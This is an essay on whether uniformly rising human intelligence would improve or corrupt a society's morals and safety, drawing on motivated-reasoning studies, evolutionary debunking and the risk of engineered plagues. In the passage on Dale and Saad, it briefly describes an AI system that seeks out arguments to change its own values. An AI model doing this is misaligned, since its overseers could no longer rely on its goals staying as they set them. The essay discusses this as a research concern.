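If there are moral truths, smarter people should have an advantage in finding them. Dung grants that, other things being equal, people who learn and reason better should also know more about morality. He mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that few great scientists supported the Nazis.

But moral mistakes are harder to notice than engineering mistakes. A bridge falls down if engineers miscalculate, whereas a slave owner who is wrong about slavery can get rich and stop the people best placed to correct him from reading or speaking. Deutsch told Harris that experiments and observations test only scientific theories, but that philosophy and mathematics are still rational. If so, moral progress depends even more on argument, and even an intelligent population can't consider objections that people are too afraid to raise.

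In an interview with The Spectator, Deutsch also described "irrational memes", ideas that spread by disabling people's ability to evaluate ideas or invent new ones. He gives antisemitism as an example. A man who reasons very well on every other subject can still believe in a secret conspiracy and decide that everyone who argues with him belongs to it, so that each good objection makes him more certain.

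### Would they act on them?

Dung disputes the step from knowing moral truths to acting on them. His argument, which resembles Häggström's about the paperclip machine, is that an agent's present goals rarely give it a reason to adopt different ones. Dung's example is a footballer who would still want his own team to win even if he knew that the other side deserved to.

Moral internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation with it. They could reply that an intelligent agent that discovered moral truths would necessarily want to act on them. In the same survey, 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward internalism. If internalism were equally popular among realists and everyone else, about 27% of metaethicists would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

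Internalism, the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate, wouldn't show that knowledge makes people better even if it were true. If Dung's unmoved ethics professor isn't making real moral judgments, as an internalist would say, then a person can be brilliant, know everything in the ethics textbooks, and still fail to make them.

Many internalists hold the milder view that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but that other motives can outweigh that motivation. This view fits most people better. Suppose a factory owner learns that her solvent is poisoning a river. She feels she ought to stop using it, but she has loans to repay and 200 employees. If she were more intelligent, she might see the harm more clearly and still keep using the solvent.

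She might also find a solvent that costs no more and poisons nobody. Deutsch's view is strongest here, because knowledge can improve people's conduct without making them less selfish. The owner no longer has to choose between her conscience and her business, and her competitors can copy the solvent even if they have no conscience.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead an agent to behave better. The agent might find that good behavior pays, acquire lasting benevolent dispositions, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge these routes insufficient or unlikely for very intelligent AI systems unless people deliberately design for them. Most humans start with an advantage, since they depend on each other and already care about somebody's welfare. Dung's argument therefore seriously weakens the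 claim that intelligent people *must* be good, but does less to weaken the claim that people usually behave better when they understand more.

### What a yearly rise would do

If Deutsch is right, and the society keeps its traditions of criticism, there is no average IQ at which it turns evil. Each year's gain should make its members a little better at noticing and correcting their mistakes. Deutsch, who told Horgan that he opposes utopianism, expects every solution to create new problems, so this work would never end. He also told Harris that no "magical force for good" prevents disasters, and that civilization might or might not learn to keep itself stable.

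The answer depends largely on where the extra points come from. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why some people can't do tasks as simple as finding the expiry date on a driver's license. Deutsch attributed the difference to what people have learned, which he calls software, except in cases such as brain damage. He said that someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have to learn much of modern intellectual culture, including its logic, to raise his IQ. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a large role for genes. Deutsch replied that adoptive parents might unconsciously respond to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but researchers have not identified such a trait, and a direct genetic influence seems the simpler explanation.

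If Deutsch is right about IQ, a society could hardly gain three points a year without spreading some of the habits of argument his hopes depend on. But if a drug produced the gain by speeding up everyone's brain, people would still have to learn those habits, and they might not.

Harris imagined artificial teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents. In one week they would do 20,000 years of thinking, and their goals might drift far from ours. Deutsch answered that they would first be only one year ahead, and that their parents could then adopt their better ideas and argue them out of the worse ones. This is easier still when everyone's intelligence rises together, as in the thought experiment, because nobody falls behind. But Deutsch's answer assumes that people keep listening to each other while their values change.

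Deep Dish quotes a debate between two podcast hosts, Vaden and Ben Chugg, about how much faster thinking would achieve. Vaden agrees with Deutsch and Pinker that the pace of progress depends on experiments, citing sleep, whose purpose scientists still don't know. Chugg imagines a copy of the Earth on which everyone's brain runs at nearly the speed of light, and expects its societies to diverge rapidly from ours. Deep Dish mostly agrees with Chugg, because a fast thinker could work productively for a very long time on what is already in the world's books. Chugg is probably right that such a society would change quickly, but it could change for the worse just as quickly.

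Evidence about how to live often arrives more slowly than evidence about sleep. Parents who try raising children more gently can't see how it turned out until the children have grown up. In the twenty years this takes, the imagined society's average IQ would climb from 100 to 160. Its members would be far better at interpreting the results, but they would still have results from only one generation.

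Criticism also needs people who see things differently. Twelve jurors who share a prejudice are unlikely to lose it by thinking faster. They need to hear from someone who knows the defendant's neighborhood. Where the government silences such people, rising intelligence may not help them be heard, because the censors become more intelligent too. Even where speech is free, people are slow to look for faults in beliefs that flatter or enrich them, and they can use greater intelligence to defend those beliefs.

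## The view that intelligence weakens moral restraint

Pessimists think intelligence helps people overcome their conscience when they want to do something wrong. A clever person can talk himself out of a scruple, or learn where it came from and stop trusting it. He may also deceive others so well that he is rarely punished for ignoring it. If the pessimists are right, rising IQ would itself make people's aims or conduct worse, which none of the other three views implies.

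Some of these abilities depend on absolute intelligence, meaning how much a person can understand and do, and others on relative intelligence, meaning how far ahead of the people around him he is. If every member of a chess club improves by the same amount, they can all solve harder chess problems, but nobody wins more games against the others.

In the thought experiment, everyone's IQ rises by the same amount each year, so relative intelligence doesn't change. A swindler with an IQ of 130 outscores about 98% of his possible victims today. In ten years he scores 160 and the average is 130, so he still outscores about 98% of them. A uniform rise therefore gives us little reason to expect more wrongdoing of the kind that depends on being cleverer than the victim.

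### Better excuses

A landlord who wants to keep a tenant's deposit will study the carpet until he finds a stain. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means using one's reasoning ability to defend a conclusion one already wants. A cleverer landlord might also find a clause in the lease that makes the tenant liable for stains, and believe he is being entirely honest.

The best-known evidence that ability makes biased reasoning worse comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), a study of why Americans keep disagreeing about factual questions, such as whether gun bans reduce crime, when evidence is available. If the reason is that many people can't interpret the evidence, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. Kahan and colleagues suspected instead that people protect their standing in their own group. A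 voter who is wrong about climate change suffers almost no harm from the mistake, since one vote changes nothing, but she may lose her friends if she disagrees with them about it. People who are good with numbers have the same reason to stay loyal, and more skill at defending their group's view.

In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then a puzzle about an imaginary study. In one version, researchers had compared cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* works through the puzzle with these figures:

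| | Crime went up | Crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime went up in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of the others, so the ban was associated with less crime. At a glance the ban looks like a failure, because the biggest number in the table is the 223 cities with a ban where crime went up, but the table includes more cities with a ban than without one. In a second version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. Two more versions had the same numbers but were about whether a skin cream cured rashes. Each person saw only one version.

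Most people (59%) got the puzzle wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban. Numeracy helped a good deal when the right answer suited a person's politics and very little when it didn't. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favored their side than when it contradicted their side. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points.

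Kahan and colleagues think people glance at the table and see the tempting wrong answer. They stop there if they like it. Otherwise they look again, and the numerate ones find the mistake. As its IQ rose, a society of such people would get better at refuting its opponents without correcting its own errors.

Even taken at face value, this result is weaker evidence that intelligence corrupts than it sounds. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be as small as 4. When the data were unwelcome, numerate people lost most of their usual advantage but weren't noticeably worse than others at accepting them. The gap grew mainly because numerate people got more of the welcome answers right.

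### Whether the result holds up

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), with 2,355 people from a panel chosen to represent the American population. They registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't pick a favorable analysis afterward. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

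People were again biased, and were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved their answers by almost exactly the same amount whether or not they liked the conclusion. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the bias was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and only 2 points among those above it. This is the opposite of the pattern in the original study, although the difference could have been chance.

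Bias toward one's own party isn't always irrational. Someone who already has good evidence that bans work may be right to distrust one table that suggests otherwise. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore asked people beforehand what they believed about the topic. Prior beliefs made a difference, but a political bias of about 8 points remained after accounting for them.

Stagnaro and colleagues also sorted the earlier independent replication attempts into one success, six failures and three mixed results. The success was *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), an Australian study of climate risk. Among the failures, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning in general but no sign that numeracy increased it. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,114 people on subjects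 such as masks and vaccines and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Stagnaro and colleagues class a 2021 preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues as mixed, though other researchers call it a failure.

A guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed Ballarini and Sloman's claim that they had failed to replicate the effect, and Kahan and Peters blamed failed replications on small, unrepresentative samples. That complaint was reasonable in 2017, but Stagnaro and colleagues answered it with a sample twice the size of the original, from a panel that one of the original authors had agreed was representative enough. Most of the studies find that people interpret evidence to fit their politics, but most don't find that numerate people do it more.

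Some results even suggest that ability helps. When Ballarini and Sloman had people consider rival readings of the data before answering, the more numerate more often chose the correct reading even though it contradicted their beliefs. In a 2023 conference poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson reported that political bias dropped significantly when they simplified the problem. A person who gains thirty IQ points should find many of today's hard problems simple, though a smarter society would presumably also argue about harder ones.

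These experiments may understate the pessimists' case, because the researchers chose the evidence and showed it to people for only a few minutes. Outside the laboratory, people spend years choosing what to read and whom to talk to, and a clever person can build a much better defense of their beliefs in that time. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* found that people who knew more were more divided over immigration. Motivated reasoning would produce this division, but the study also allows for other explanations. For example, people who know more may better understand which policies fit their existing values.

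Making excuses is a kind of wrongdoing that could increase as average intelligence rises, because a landlord who has to convince only himself doesn't need to be cleverer than his tenant. But he also gets better at noticing a flimsy excuse, and so does his wife, who may question him. The greater danger is a whole group that wants the same excuse, such as the owners of a polluting industry or the majority in a divided country. None of its members gains by finding the flaw, and outsiders who find it may have no power. Intelligence doesn't prevent this, since educated people have helped to plan atrocities.

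It isn't clear that groups like that need much intelligence. Kahan and colleagues point out that people of modest ability can easily believe what their friends believe, because they only have to know what that is. If nearly everyone can already deceive themselves well enough to keep a slave or hate a neighbor, another thirty points may make people more eloquent but no crueler. Kahan and colleagues also stress that very few factual questions become tests of loyalty. On the rest, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, abler people use their ability to get the facts right. For intelligence to corrupt the society in this way, many more questions would have to become tests of loyalty, and there is no obvious reason why rising intelligence would cause that.

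### Losing confidence in morality

A landlord who uses a clause in the lease to persuade himself that he isn't stealing still believes that theft is wrong. A more thoughtful landlord might ask why he believes that, and find the answer unsatisfactory.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the worry with a story adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the story, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have any reason to hold the belief, since you would have held it whether or not it was true. But you shouldn't conclude that it is false, because the pill might have given you a true belief by luck. One species of baobab is in fact native to Australia.

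The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection shaped our values and that it doesn't track moral truth. The conclusion is that our values are unjustified, even if some happen to be correct.

Joyce and Sharon Street published the two best-known versions in 2006. Joyce argues that people have an inborn capacity for moral judgment because it helped their ancestors cooperate. If so, we can explain why people believe cheating is wrong without assuming that it is, and their belief is no evidence that cheating is wrong. Street argues that our ancestors' reproductive success depended on caring for their children and returning favors, not on knowing moral truths, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that best helped them reproduce were also the true ones.

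A similar argument applies to upbringing. A man who thinks bullfighting is a noble art may realize that he would find it barbaric if he had grown up in Stockholm instead of Seville. If his only argument for his view is that his father held it, he has some reason to be less sure.

A pessimist can add that a man who stops trusting all his moral beliefs would keep his ambition but lose one of the restraints on it. He can want power without believing that it is objectively good, but he may need to believe that betrayal is wrong in order to give up power for a friend's sake. The psychologists Zakharin and Bates found that more intelligent British adults endorse moral principles somewhat less strongly, though weaker agreement on a questionnaire isn't the same as worse behavior.

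However, much moral restraint comes from love, sympathy, shame and the fear of losing friends, which don't depend on beliefs about moral truth. A mother who learns that natural selection made her love her daughter doesn't usually love her less. If moral knowledge can leave conduct unchanged, as it does for Dung's unmoved ethics professor, then moral doubt can too.

Debunking can also make people kinder. Suppose a woman distrusts foreigners and learns that her distrust may be left over from a time when people lived in small rival bands. She now has as much reason to doubt her distrust as to doubt her scruples, and perhaps more, because it never helped her much to tell which foreigners are dangerous.

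Several philosophers use evolutionary arguments against some values and not others. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's welfare, because natural selection explains selfishness much better than it explains equal concern for strangers. François Jaquet makes a similar argument against the belief that animals matter less because they aren't human, and Isaac Wiegman makes one against the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. A society that accepted these arguments would be less selfish and less vengeful.

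Joshua Greene argues that evolution casts more doubt on absolute moral rules than on the aim of producing the best results. One such rule forbids killing an innocent person to save several others. Someone who gave up that rule might save more lives, but he might also persuade himself to commit a massacre by overestimating the good it would do.

Dale and Saad worry that an AI system with good values that came across arguments like these would apply them too broadly. If it rejected prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from tribal feeling, it might also reject the belief that friends and family matter, which may have the same origin. People could easily make this mistake too. Dale and Saad also describe a system that would rather have different values and seeks out the arguments most likely to change them. An ambitious politician might likewise read Joyce on the origins of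 honesty but not examine the origins of ambition.

They advise changing too little rather than too much, because one bad change in values could make a safe and powerful system dangerous, while a missed improvement can be made later. They also suggest requiring broad agreement among systems with very different outlooks, since an argument that persuades one may not persuade the rest. Most human societies already have a similar safeguard, though purging dissenters would weaken it. A Catholic, a utilitarian and someone who has never read any philosophy will not all abandon the same moral restraint at the same time.

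The ability to follow Street's debunking argument depends on absolute intelligence, not on being smarter than other people, so people in a society with an average IQ of 130 might discuss it casually. But they would discuss the replies just as casually. One reply is that an argument against nearly everything we value is more likely to contain a mistake than to be right. Street herself concluded that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, somewhat as the rules of etiquette do, not that anything is permissible. On her view, evolution helps to determine what is right instead of hiding it from us.

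Debunking would make corruption inevitable only if nearly everyone accepted the sweeping version of the argument, rejected every reply, and had only moral theory to keep them decent. This seems unlikely at any level of intelligence. It is much more plausible that debunking would make some people worse and others better, and that the balance would depend on which beliefs they examined first.

### Cunning

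The biologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne were watching baboons in southern Africa when they saw an adult female dig up some food. A young male nearby looked around and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother ran over and chased the female away, and he ate the food.

Byrne and Whiten collected many reports of this kind and in 1988 edited a book called *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The book gave its name to the hypothesis that primates, including humans, became intelligent largely because they had to deal with each other. Nicholas Humphrey had argued in 1976 that apes are far more intelligent than they need to be to find food, but that living among other clever apes might require that intelligence. An ape that can fool its rivals leaves more offspring, so the next generation is harder to fool, and the apes that do best in it are cleverer still.

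The pessimist concludes that a rise in IQ improves a faculty that evolved partly for cheating and deceit, and that a society whose average IQ rose by three points a year would therefore become more deceitful each year.

But cheating benefits an animal only if others cooperate. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that animals can evolve to help unrelated animals that later help them in return, provided they can recognize those that take help and never give it. This takes a good memory and some judgment. Natural selection can therefore favor intelligence in cooperative animals too, since they have to choose partners and remember which ones have returned their help.

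The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in 1989, from how people solve logic puzzles, that they have a special ability to spot cheats, separate from their general reasoning. Suppose a bar may serve beer only to adults, and you have four cards, each with a customer's drink on one side and age on the other. You can see "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", and must decide which cards to turn over to check that the bar is obeying the rule. Most people correctly choose "beer" and "16", but most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, even though the logic is the same. Her critics think differences in the puzzles' wording explain much of this result.

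If she is right, that is only partly reassuring, because a separate ability for spotting cheats might not improve when general intelligence does. General intelligence helps a fraudster plan a long financial fraud, but the victims might be no better at sensing that something is wrong. On the other hand, modern societies catch fraudsters through auditors, detectives and journalists, who rely on general reasoning rather than instinct and would also gain three IQ points a year.

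It is hard to tell how much of human intelligence came from cheating and how much from cooperating, because each would have driven the other. The answer may not matter much for the society, because people can use an ability for things it didn't evolve for. Human hands didn't evolve to play the piano, and the ability to imagine what other people believe is as useful for teaching as for swindling.

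The success of cunning depends mostly on relative intelligence, as the hypothesis itself implies. The apes in Humphrey's story kept getting cleverer because their rivals kept catching up, which cancelled each gain. The young baboon's trick worked because his mother believed him. If her intelligence had risen as much as his, she might have looked for a wound first. When everyone's intelligence rises together, neither deceivers nor their targets gain an obvious advantage.

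A uniform rise does give people an advantage over anything that doesn't rise with them, such as animals and old rules. Humans are already so far ahead of pigs that another thirty points would hardly change what we can do to them, but those points could help people get around old rules. In year ten, accountants with an average IQ of 130 would be looking for loopholes in a tax code that legislators wrote when the average was 100. The legislators would by then be just as clever, but they would still have to notice each loophole and pass a law to close it.

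If the society takes five years to correct its rules, the people exploiting them would always be about 15 points ahead of the people who wrote them. That could make fraud more common than it is now, starting within the first few years. But the lead would stay at about 15 points, and it would disappear five years after the average stopped rising. It would keep growing only if the society became slower and slower at correcting its rules even as its legislators became more intelligent.

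## The view that smarter people are more dangerous without being worse

People who hold the fourth view think that a few people will always want to kill millions of others, and that rising intelligence will enable more of them to do it. They worry mainly about harms that a country might not survive, such as an engineered plague. A country survives tax fraud, so legislators can close a loophole after people have used it.

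### Persson and Savulescu's argument

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made this case in a 2008 paper on cognitive enhancement, which means any deliberate increase of human intelligence, whether by drugs, genetics, devices or education. The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims in order to attack them. (He is not the Sam Harris who interviewed Deutsch.)

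Persson and Savulescu claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions, for example with nuclear or biological weapons, and smarter people would speed science up. Only a tiny fraction of humanity may want to cause such harm, but a population of billions is bound to include some who do. Moral enhancement, meaning deliberately improving people's motives, could prevent the danger only if it were far more powerful than anything possible now or likely soon. They conclude that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and that cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until someone finds an effective way to improve people morally.

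In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu complain that Harris ignored the words "in one respect" and treated them as opponents of science. But they were less careful in their 2008 paper. In a passage quoted in the Oxford Martin School's essay, they call the growth of knowledge "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". They have also speculated that technology became bad overall around the middle of the twentieth century, when a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world, and that it will remain so until people can handle such weapons responsibly.

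Persson and Savulescu blame a mismatch between human psychology and modern technology. For most of history, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Like Singer, they think evolution left people with little concern for outsiders. The worst outcome they consider is "Ultimate Harm", which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They expect many more people, perhaps millions, to become able to cause it this century.

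### Whether harming is easier than helping

Most people with a car could kill several pedestrians today by driving into a crowd, but few will ever have a chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu also cite the Virginia Tech gunman, who killed 32 people in a couple of minutes in 2007. Harris responds with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped overpower a man trying to blow up a plane near Detroit in 2009. The plane was carrying 290 people, about nine times as many as the gunman killed. Persson and Savulescu reply that such chances are extremely rare. Unlike a killer, who can create his own opportunity, a rescuer has to be present when someone else creates a threat.

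Harris's vaccine example is stronger. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967 and eradicated the disease in about ten years, and its eradication will go on saving lives indefinitely. But the campaign had to cover every country, including the worst run. Someone who released a modified smallpox virus in the world's major airports could start an epidemic much faster. Colonists spread smallpox with infected blankets without knowing how the disease worked, while protecting people from it required medical research. An attacker can also switch to a disease that has no vaccine.

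Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards. Anyone can bring it down by removing one card, but nearly all the cards must stay in place to keep it up. Harris objects that if a madman is about to set off a doomsday machine, whoever kills him saves the world as quickly as he would have destroyed it. They answer that the rescue lasts only until the next madman comes along, while the destruction would have been permanent.

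Persson and Savulescu seem right that harming people is easier than helping them, but this has always been true, and very few drivers deliberately drive into crowds. Persson and Savulescu themselves point out that pilots, doctors and chefs are responsible for hundreds of lives, and that laws and safety measures discourage them from abusing their position.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt, an essayist who favors raising human intelligence, starts from the same asymmetry but reaches the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Because great harm takes fewer ideas than great good, tsvibt argues, extra intelligence should help people do good more than it helps them do harm. It should help most with problems that allow only one attempt, because people have to solve those by thinking ahead rather than by trial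 and error.

The argument that higher intelligence would not make people more dangerous is convincing for harms that anyone can already inflict. Another thirty IQ points would not help someone drive a car into a crowd. The argument is much weaker for harms that are slightly too difficult for the people who want to cause them, which may include engineered plagues.

### How many people could do it

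Suppose that designing a plague that would kill hundreds of millions requires an IQ above 160 on today's scale. In a world of 8 billion people with an average IQ of 100, about 250,000 people have an IQ that high. If the average rises by three points a year, 11 million will after five years and 180 million after ten.

Let *N* be the number of people able to do it, and *p* the chance that any one of them does it in a given year. The chance that a particular person does not is 1 − *p*. If everyone acts independently, the chance that nobody does it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

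If one able person in a million tries each year, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, then *p* is one in a billion. The last column shows what happens if *p* is a thousand times smaller.

| Years from now | People above 160 | Yearly risk if *p* is one in a billion | Yearly risk if *p* is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 0.025% | 0.00003% |
| 5 | 11 million | 1.1% | 0.001% |
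| 10 | 180 million | 17% | 0.02% |
| 15 | 1.3 billion | 72% | 0.13% |
| 20 | 4 billion | 98% | 0.4% |

Nobody in this example becomes more malicious, since the share of able people who try stays at one in a million. The yearly risk still climbs from negligible to near certainty in the third column. In the fourth, it would stay below 1% even if all 8 billion people counted as able, although a small yearly risk adds up over time. The risk depends heavily on *p*, and nobody knows its value.

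A long period of safety with few capable people is weak evidence that the world would be safe with many. Suppose 250,000 people could have released such a plague at any time in the past fifty years and none did. That record would be unsurprising even if *p* were as high as one in five million. At that value of *p*, the yearly risk with 11 million capable people would be almost 90%.

The starting number is uncertain too. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the same author's essay on the case against raising intelligence, points out that the average of 100 comes from the richest and healthiest countries, so applying it to the whole world exaggerates the number of very high scorers. With a world average of 90, only about 12,000 people would score above 160 today. But at three points a year, the average would reach 100 in a little over three years, so the lower starting point would only delay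 the example.

### What the formula leaves out

Ability alone is rarely enough to make someone dangerous. Persson and Savulescu worry about terrorists who might plant dirty bombs in twenty large cities, but those terrorists would need plutonium, which nobody can get through intelligence alone. Where governments can guard an essential material, the number of dangerous people depends more on how well they guard it than on IQ. Money and the need for accomplices can also be barriers, since a plot that takes ten people gives the police ten chances to find an informer.

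The formula also assumes that people act independently, but they join movements and copy each other. Suppose the able people belong to groups of a hundred whose members all attack together or not at all. If each group has a one-in-a-billion chance of attacking successfully, the risk in year ten is about 0.2% instead of 17%. But if one group's attack encourages others, a world that survives the first attack may soon face several more.

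Doing the damage may also become easier. Inventing a method can take an IQ of 160, while following published instructions takes much less. If the required IQ falls from 160 by one point a year while the average rises by three, about 730 million people would be capable of it after ten years. Even if the average stayed at 100, there would be 3.4 million, nearly fourteen times as many as today. Persson and Savulescu similarly say that ordinary science and education are already increasing the danger.

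Harris thinks they pay too little attention to accidents. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that just one could be too many. Intelligent laboratory workers should make fewer careless mistakes, so a rise in IQ might reduce the danger from accidents. But they may also work with more dangerous things, such as a virus that no laboratory has handled before, and could make a mistake with it even if they never made one with yeast.

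### Whether defenders could keep up

Hunt would not guess whether smarter corporate villains or smarter regulators would win. In the example, there are about 720 times as many able people by year ten as there are today. To keep the yearly risk where it started, the defenders would have to cut the share of attempts that succeed from one in a thousand to about one in 720,000.

In year ten, about 180 of the 180 million people able to release a plague would try to, and nearly all the others, including some detectives and vaccine designers, would want to stop them. In tsvibt's view, strong majorities usually control the few people who break moral rules, and making everyone smarter helps them do so. If only a minority became smarter, its members might escape control. According to Live Science, an equal boost for everyone is highly improbable because the "haves" would benefit more than the "have-nots",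 but the thought experiment assumes one.

Even an equal rise in intelligence might help attackers more than defenders. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects reasons to expect this, though its author doesn't believe all of them. The essay is about people who do dangerous AI research, but the same reasoning applies to people who make pathogens. An inventor may lack only a good idea, which intelligence helps to supply. Controlling the invention requires explaining the danger to the public, giving legislators time to take it in, and negotiating with other countries, and intelligence speeds these things up less. The essay adds that there may be a threshold beyond which evasion overwhelms enforcement, as can happen with tax evasion and pirated films.

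Medicine has similar delays. In 2011, Persson and Savulescu described an Ebola vaccine that worked in monkeys only if they received it within thirty minutes of exposure. A brilliant team might design a better vaccine in an afternoon and still need months to test it, make it and deliver it to billions of people. Other defenses can be put in place before an attack. If engineers made it cheap to filter the air in every school, office and airport, they would limit the spread of many airborne diseases at once, including ones nobody had invented yet.

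Hunt's question probably has no general answer. Defenders have far more people and money, but an attacker chooses the time and the weapon, and in some cases needs to succeed only once. A smarter society would be safer from weapons that are slow to build and hard to hide than from those that one person could make quietly and that would spread by themselves.

### Whether intelligence brings power

The example assumes that clever people can get what they want on a large scale. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who questioned Deutsch about IQ, disputes this in an essay on intelligence and power. When someone asked him to define intelligence, he called it the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realized he had more or less defined intelligence as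 power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, not because he can outthink them all. One of Patel's readers asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence may be one of several things a ruler needs, along with charisma and a willingness to take risks.

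Patel's point is reassuring only about catastrophes that require many people's cooperation. A dictator can't start a war unless soldiers obey him, and raising everyone's IQ gives him no obvious new way to make them obey, but a biologist working alone on a pathogen needs no followers or authority. Rising intelligence would therefore add most to the harm people can do alone. Such harm used to be small, which is why history's worst killers have been rulers rather than scientists.

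Patel uses the steam engineer Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, to show how little a person may gain from his own ability. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and they helped it build a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Jones argues that this is because smarter societies cooperate and save more. The national correlation probably overstates the effect of IQ, because rich countries can also afford the schools and health care that raise test scores.

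A society with an average IQ of 130 could therefore gain much more power than its members gained individually. That power might be terrible for neighbors whose averages had not risen too, as the British Empire was for many of the people it conquered.

Pinker argues that new knowledge depends on experiments, which suggests that intelligence has diminishing returns. Someone designing a weapon would also have to run tests, which take time and equipment and may attract attention. This is a good reason to doubt that people with IQs of 250 could do almost anything they liked. It is much less reassuring about the worked example, which assumes only that more people will have abilities that 250,000 people already have.

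### What human history suggests

Phil Torres (2010), in *If Only We Were Smarter!*, argues that intelligence has already proved dangerous, because people have done more damage as they have become smarter. Early humans had larger brains than their ancestors and made the first stone tools, which seem to have favored people with still larger brains. By about 300,000 years ago, people were fitting several parts together into a single tool. Large animals later died out in many places where humans arrived, probably because of both hunting and natural changes in climate. Species are now disappearing at roughly 100 times the normal rate, and Torres cites expert estimates of a 25% to 50% chance that humanity will destroy itself within a century.

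Torres calls this a correlation, and much of it may have another cause. People who lived 30,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but could not have threatened the whole planet. Since then, the population has grown enormously and knowledge has accumulated, so a physicist of ordinary talent can now use what Newton never knew. This suggests that these changes, rather than greater ability, produced most of the recent increase in destructive power. That may not be reassuring about the imagined society, since a smarter population would presumably add to that knowledge faster. The estimates of self-destruction are also educated guesses, because nobody has a record of whether earlier civilizations survived this stage.

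In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) interpret the same history very differently. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humor, and Bostrom and Ord think we may be equally unable to imagine the benefits of becoming smarter ourselves. But the tribe could not have foreseen nuclear weapons either, so the story gives us more reason to be uncertain about the effects of greater intelligence than to be optimistic about them.

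### The reversal test

Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord suspect that many people oppose cognitive enhancement because they are biased toward the way things are. In one study they cite, two groups of Californians, one with reliable electricity service and one with unreliable service, were asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred to keep what they had, and fewer than 6% of either group wanted what the other had.

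"The Reversal Test: Eliminating Status Quo Bias in Applied Ethics" proposes a test for this bias. Anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad for society should also consider whether less would be good. Most people say it wouldn't, which implies that the present average is better than anything slightly higher or lower. Very few of the many possible levels of intelligence can be better than the levels just above and below them, so people who hold this view need to explain why ours is one of them.

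Evolution may have already found the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord reply that evolution selects for having descendants, not for good lives or safe societies. Larger brains also used to be a disadvantage because they needed more food when food was scarce and made childbirth more dangerous, but modern societies have reduced both problems.

Another explanation is that the change itself would do harm, even if the new level were better. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second thought experiment. A poison gets into the water and causes mild brain damage, so everyone takes a gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and people will become smarter than they ever were. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. They conclude that raising intelligence would also be good if there had never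 been any poison.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt applies the test to human extinction, arguing that making people less intelligent wouldn't make extinction less likely and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest possible, so raising it would probably reduce the risk.

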